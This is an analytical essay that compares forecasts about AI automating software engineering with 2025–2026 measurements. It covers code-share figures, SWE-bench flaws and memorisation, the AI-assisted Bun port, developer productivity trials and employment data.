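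Suppose that in 2022 a forecaster expects AI's score on a mathematics benchmark to rise from 10% by 10 points a year, reaching 90% in 2030. The forecaster expects AGI to arrive at that point. The score instead rises by 20 points a year and reaches 90% in 2026, but AGI doesn't arrive until 2040. The benchmark forecast was too slow, but the AGI date was ten years too early because the forecaster wrongly assumed that a score of 90% meant AGI.

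Much of the disagreement about AGI dates is about how well benchmarks measure progress towards AGI. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland, who expected AGI in about 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that it is several decades away. Someone in Erdil's position could expect benchmark scores to rise as fast as Lifland does, but think they are a worse measure of progress towards AGI than Lifland thinks. A correct benchmark forecast would then not support either AGI date over the other.

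The 2025 revenue figures are evidence against one version of this view, that AI becomes impressive quickly but useful slowly. Revenue rose almost fivefold in a year, beating even the forecasts of people who expected fast progress, so customers evidently found AI useful enough to pay for. But revenue can grow enormously while AI does only part of people's jobs, so this growth doesn't establish the early dates either.

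The explanation that a benchmark was a poor guide to AGI is much less convincing if a forecaster offers it only after the result, because it would let them keep the same date whatever happened. Forecasters can avoid this by writing down beforehand how a result would change their forecast. For example, someone with a 30% chance of AGI by 2035 might think there is a 40% chance that an AI system will have run a small business for a year without help by the end of 2028. They could commit to raising their forecast to 42% if that happens and lowering it to 22% if it doesn't. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, those two numbers average 30%, so they pass the revision test, and readers could check at the end of 2028 whether the forecaster made the promised change.

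## Forecasts of automated software engineering compared with measurements

Forecasts that AI will take over software engineering are easier to check than forecasts of AGI. Some of their deadlines have passed, and researchers have measured how AI changes programmers' work. However, people often treat five different claims as one:

1. **AI writes most lines of code.** An engineer asks for a feature, and AI produces most of the text of the program.
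2. **AI completes set coding tasks.** Somebody describes a bug or a feature, and an AI system delivers a change that works.
3. **AI does an engineer's whole job.** It also finds out what users need, chooses a design and deals with the problems that appear months later.
4. **A company needs no human coders.** The rest of its staff can get all the software they need from AI.
5. **Engineers lose their jobs.** Fewer people work as software engineers because of AI.

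The claims needn't come true in this order. If AI lets three engineers do the work of four, a company that has no use for extra software can dismiss the fourth, even though AI can't do anyone's whole job. Another company might let AI write 95% of its code and hire more engineers because each one now produces more.

### Which claims require AGI

AI doesn't have to be general to write most of a company's code or complete set tasks. Current systems do a good deal of both without meeting most definitions of AGI. Job losses don't require AGI either, as the example of the four engineers shows.

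Whether a company can do without coders depends partly on the software it needs. A shop that needs only a simple website may already be able to do without them. A company with a large product still needs somebody to decide what the software should do, but that person could be a manager who has never written code. The AI Futures Project's automated coder is a weaker milestone than doing without coders, because a company that reached it might still prefer to keep some engineers.

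People disagree most about automating the whole job of software engineering. One view is that a system narrower than AGI would be enough, because automatic tests make software unusually well suited to reinforcement learning and the work needs no robot body. On this view, a system could overtake people at software while remaining poor at nursing or teaching.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, takes a similar view of AI research. He doesn't expect systems "as smart as people in all ways" by 2028, but he thinks they could transform the world without reaching that level. His views appear in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, a summary of an interview by the journalist Will Douglas Heaven.

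The opposing view is that tests are only useful once somebody has decided what the program should do. An engineer who builds a payroll program has to learn how the company pays people who leave mid-month, notice when two managers have given her contradictory instructions, and judge whether a shortcut would expose everyone's salary. Her next project may be about hospital beds, so an AI system that could do all this would need to understand many kinds of work besides programming.

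How general the system must be therefore depends on how far a company can separate coding from the rest of the job. A narrow system may be enough if managers can write precise instructions and tests. But if the system has to work out the requirements itself, it will need most of the abilities that office work requires, and would come close to meeting definitions of AGI based on computer work.

### Amodei's 90% forecast

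Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the best-known forecast about AI-written code in March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said of a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" that "I think we'll be there in three to six months." He added that within twelve months AI might be writing "essentially all of the code." Those periods ended in September 2025 for 90% and March 2026 for essentially all code.

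Amodei was making the first of the five claims. He added that programmers would still have to specify what the software should do, make the overall design decisions, fit new code to existing code and judge whether a design was secure. As long as some of this work remained, he expected AI to make programmers more productive. He thought AI would eventually take over these tasks too, which he called "islands", but he gave no date.

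He didn't say whose code he meant, and the result depends on it. The broadest meaning is all new code in the world. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-generated functions (small units of code) in more than 30 million contributions to the code-sharing site GitHub. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States.

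Other researchers count pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program that colleagues usually review before merging. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traces of AI in 17% of merged pull requests by the end of the study. The true share must be at least that high, because AI can write code without leaving a trace.

A narrower meaning is the code at companies that use AI heavily. Anthropic says its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Google has put AI's share of its new code at 75%. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company that had labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-created by April 2026.

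| What "the code" could mean | AI's share | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Python functions in the United States | 29% | Daniotti and colleagues' estimate |
| Merged pull requests in a large sample | At least 17% | *Comprehension Audits* |
| New code at Google | 75% | Google |
| Merged code at Anthropic | Over 80% | Anthropic |
| Pull requests at one mid-sized company | About 90% | The company's own labels |

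Amodei's forecast was far off if he meant all code. If he meant code at companies like his own, he was roughly right about the level but may have been too early. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI's share of code rose fastest after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, two months after his deadline. Amodei has said the forecast came true at Anthropic, but Anthropic's published figure of "over 80%" is for May 2026 and doesn't show that the share had reached 90% by September 2025.

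The two large companies reported their own figures, and both sell AI coding tools. It is also unclear how they count a line that AI suggests and an engineer then rewrites. At the company with the labels, a whole pull request counts as AI-created, no matter how much of it a person changed.

Even an accurate figure for the share of code written by AI doesn't show whether AI has replaced any of the engineers' work or whether the extra code was worth having. Suppose a team writes 10,000 lines a month by hand and then starts using AI, which adds another 90,000. AI now writes 90% of the code, but the engineers still write as much by hand as they did before.

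### Forecasts about the whole job

Amodei made a much bolder forecast in the same conversation, saying that in two, three or maybe four years, AI would be able to do anything a person can do on a computer, including tasks that take months. He put his confidence at "maybe 70 or 80 percent". This forecast covers an engineer's whole job and every other remote job, and the predicted date falls between March 2027 and March 2029.

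At Davos in January 2026 he gave an earlier date, saying that AI might be six to twelve months away from doing most, or maybe all, of what software engineers do from start to finish. That range ends in January 2027. "Most" and "all" are very different standards, because the last few parts of the job could be the ones that require a person.

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026, Amodei said that AI had progressed about as fast as he expected overall, though he might not have predicted the direction it took in code. He complained that people had taken his 90% forecast to mean that companies would need 90% fewer engineers. He distinguished AI writing the code from AI doing all of an engineer's current tasks, and both from a fall in demand for engineers. He expected that fall to come eventually, but thought engineers could move to higher-level work before then.

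In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said that Meta and other companies would probably have an AI that year that could work as a sort of "mid-level engineer" and write code. This forecast is harder to classify because the job title suggests the whole job, which normally includes taking responsibility for a feature over several weeks, but writing code could mean only completing set tasks.

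On the stricter reading, the forecast failed. The longest 80% time horizon METR had measured by the end of 2025 was under an hour, and a company would not keep an engineer it could trust only with tasks that short. On the looser reading, Zuckerberg was arguably right, because AI systems could by then fix many bugs from a written description. He gave no test for deciding which reading was correct.

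### SWE-bench and set tasks

People usually cite SWE-bench Verified as evidence that AI can complete predefined coding tasks. Its 500 problems come from open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the code from before it was fixed, and proposes a change. The change succeeds if it passes tests hidden from the model.

OpenAI helped to create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its earlier model o3 could not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions.

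In one problem, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that didn't appear in the description, so a model could fix the bug correctly and still fail by using another name. In another, the description covered one bug, but the tests checked for three.

If 59.4% of the 138 problems were flawed, that is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole collection. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. A model could therefore reach the scores forecast in *AI 2027* (85%) and in the survey that Epoch AI analysed (88%) only by passing some flawed problems, which changes how to grade those forecasts.

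Models can pass such problems if they have seen the answers. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the description, for some of the problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's private reasoning included details of a later version of the software that revealed what the hidden tests would require. SWE-bench Verified scores can therefore be too high because models have memorized answers, as well as too low because of bad tests.

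OpenAI recommended a harder collection, SWE-bench Pro, instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The company then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew this recommendation too.

If 30% of the tasks were broken, a score of 80.3% must include at least ten percentage points from broken tasks. Some of those passes may be good solutions that happened to satisfy an unreasonable test. Others may be incomplete solutions, because some of the tests didn't check the whole feature. The 57-point increase is still too large for the broken tasks alone to explain, so it is good evidence that models improved, but the exact score is much less informative.

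### A million lines in eleven days

A 2026 project at Anthropic shows what AI can do with a very large assigned task. Jarred Sumner, who works there and co-founded Bun, a program that runs JavaScript software, used Claude to translate Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust.

According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, he divided the work among four groups of 16 Claude agents, which translated 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days. Two further reviews checked each change for faults before an agent saved it. At first none of the Rust code compiled, meaning the computer couldn't turn it into a working program. Claude then fixed about 1,600 errors in around 12 hours.

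The project took 11 days and added more than a million lines. Sumner says he didn't expect it to work when he began (quoted in Willison, 2026). In July, Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside the published version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, which suggests that many people were already running the new version of Bun.

The port is similar in size to the unaided multi-week project that would lead Sarma and colleagues to rethink long AGI timelines. Anthropic says that such projects used to take years, and that individual developers there had moved ten other codebases to new languages in a month. But the agents didn't complete the port unaided, because Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading their output, looking for problems and changing their instructions.

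The task was also unusually well defined. The old program showed exactly what the new one should do, and Bun already had tests with a million checks that worked regardless of the language Bun was written in. Most software projects begin with a vague request and no tests. The port is therefore strong evidence that AI can complete large, well-defined tasks, but weak evidence that it can do an engineer's whole job.

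### Trials with individual developers

Researchers have also measured whether AI helps engineers get more done. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a careful early trial run by METR, found that AI slowed developers down. The 16 developers had worked on their projects for five years on average and supplied 246 real tasks that took about two hours each.

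For each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%.

The models behind that result are now obsolete, and the setting favoured people because the developers knew their large, demanding projects extremely well. The mistaken impressions are still relevant because much of the later evidence about productivity comes from asking people how much AI helps them.

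METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Its results, which METR (2026) published in February, pointed towards a speed-up:

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

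Both of the later intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. The trial left out many of the cases where AI helps most, so the true speed-up was probably larger. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off more people.

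In May, METR (2026) published a survey in which the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents reported smaller gains in the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

The first trial gives a rough idea of how inflated such answers might be. Developers in that trial thought tasks took 80% of the normal time when they took 119%, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents overestimated by the same factor, "three times as fast" would mean about twice as fast. The two groups used very different tools, so the error could now be larger or smaller.

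### A company that doubled its pull requests

He and colleagues followed an entire company instead of separate tasks. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within 12 months. The researchers had records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase might have come from other changes at the company, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and used colleagues whose AI use had not changed to account for company-wide trends. Their cautious estimate was that AI had raised output to 1.46 times its previous level.

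Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising over the following months. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two stricter methods put the average gain at only about 14% and 18%, and the 18% figure could easily be due to chance. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows with use.

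The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, which suggests that people weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. Adopting AI increased output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which was not statistically significant. Forecasts based on new projects could therefore overestimate the gains for banks and governments, which run a lot of old software.

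The extra code meant that each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from 19% to 84%. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, so quality didn't suddenly collapse, but that measure would miss faults that nobody had noticed yet.

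This was close to an ideal company for AI, because it sold AI features itself and put no limit on what developers could spend on the tools. He and his colleagues therefore regard its results as an upper bound rather than a typical case.

### More code, but not many more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub to see how much of the extra code written with AI tools reached users. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. A same-year comparison would have been less reliable because many of the developers in the comparison group were probably using AI privately.

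The table shows average output after developers had adopted all three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

If a developer produced 17.3 times as many lines of code while typing the same number by hand, AI would be writing 94% of the code. That would satisfy Amodei's forecast, but the developer would release only 30% more software.

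Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps rose overall from mid-2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for themselves, which is a large part of the industry.

The explanation Demirer and colleagues favour is that people have become the bottleneck. AI writes code quickly, but somebody still has to review it, combine it with other work and decide when to release it. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. Their estimate is 0.25, which is low. If code and human work are equally important, an elasticity of 0.25 gives this simplified formula:

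output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

Both inputs, code and human work, start at 1. If code doubles and human work stays the same, output rises to 1.21 times its original level. With eight times as much code, it rises to 1.26 times, and adding more code after that makes no noticeable difference.

The factor of eight comes from Anthropic, whose contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that coding agents have more than doubled the total output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumes each line is as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

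Kwa's estimate is compatible with a low elasticity if engineers use the time they save. Suppose coding used to take half of an engineer's day and now takes almost none. The engineer can do twice as much of the other work, and with eight times as much code the formula gives 2.5 times the output instead of 1.26 times. The gain from AI therefore depends heavily on how engineers use the saved time. It would also be smaller if AI writes more lines than a person would for the same job.

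Epoch AI examined the public code of OpenAI's Codex and found further signs of large gains. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced changes that AI models estimated would take an experienced engineer more than 24 hours without AI. Nobody repeated the work by hand to check these estimates.

### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI claims to have automated part of a more difficult job, that of a researcher. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) announced on 6 September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

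According to Fortune (2026), the next goal is to build, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that could choose its own research questions and work with less supervision. The intern's achievement therefore counts as completing set tasks, while the 2028 goal is closer to doing a whole job.

OpenAI measured its researchers' use of AI and found that, by mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work in the research department. The agents mostly wrote code, gave technical help and monitored experiments. High-level planning was only a tiny part of their output.

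People also had to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If, hypothetically, 80% of such tasks succeeded, fewer than 40% would have succeeded without help. OpenAI says that agents need more steering as tasks get harder, so they probably need even more help with work that takes several days.

OpenAI produced these figures, used an AI system to judge whether tasks had succeeded, and left out cases where the outcome was unclear. Some interventions may also have been minor, such as a user changing their mind. The high intervention rate is still more believable than the claim about the intern, because OpenAI wants to show rapid progress and the rate is evidence that its best users still supervise their agents closely.

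### Employment

Data on developers' jobs are less conclusive. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University analysed American payroll records and found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers had held up.

The decline is consistent with AI taking over the simple tasks that companies used to give beginners, but it began when the best systems could do little more than suggest short pieces of code. Interest rates had also risen sharply in 2022, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. These changes could have hurt beginners most, because a hiring freeze mainly affects people who don't have a job yet. The data also end in mid-2025, before most of the growth in AI-written code.

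The company whose pull requests per developer doubled provides a small piece of evidence against rapid job losses. Its total pull requests rose to 3.1 times the earlier level, while pull requests per active developer rose to 2.09 times. This means about 1.5 times as many people were submitting code, even though AI created 90% of the pull requests. Some of the additional people may have been managers who had written little code before, rather than new engineers.

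A forecast that AI will cost software engineers their jobs has to include a forecast of how much software people will want to buy. A company whose engineers can each produce twice as much software needs half as many of them only if it wants the same amount of software as before. If it has a long list of unbuilt features, it may keep everyone or hire more.

### The five claims in late 2026

| Claim | Requires AGI? | Best evidence | Present status |
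|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes most lines of code | No | Over 80% of merged code at Anthropic, but 29% of American Python functions in Daniotti and colleagues' estimate | True at some companies by their own figures, but not established for code in general |
| AI completes set coding tasks | No | The port of Bun, and the rise from 23.3% to 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro despite its broken tasks | True for many well-defined tasks, often with human help on longer ones |
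| AI does an engineer's whole job | Disputed | Human intervention in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI | Not achieved in any of the published measurements |
| A company needs no human coders | Probably not, if other staff can specify and check the software | Engineers still direct and review AI's work at OpenAI, Anthropic and the company He and colleagues studied | Possible for very simple needs, but not achieved at any of these three companies |
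| Engineers lose their jobs | No | A fall of nearly 20% among the youngest American developers by mid-2025, with several possible causes | Unresolved for beginners, with no sign of a general collapse in these data |
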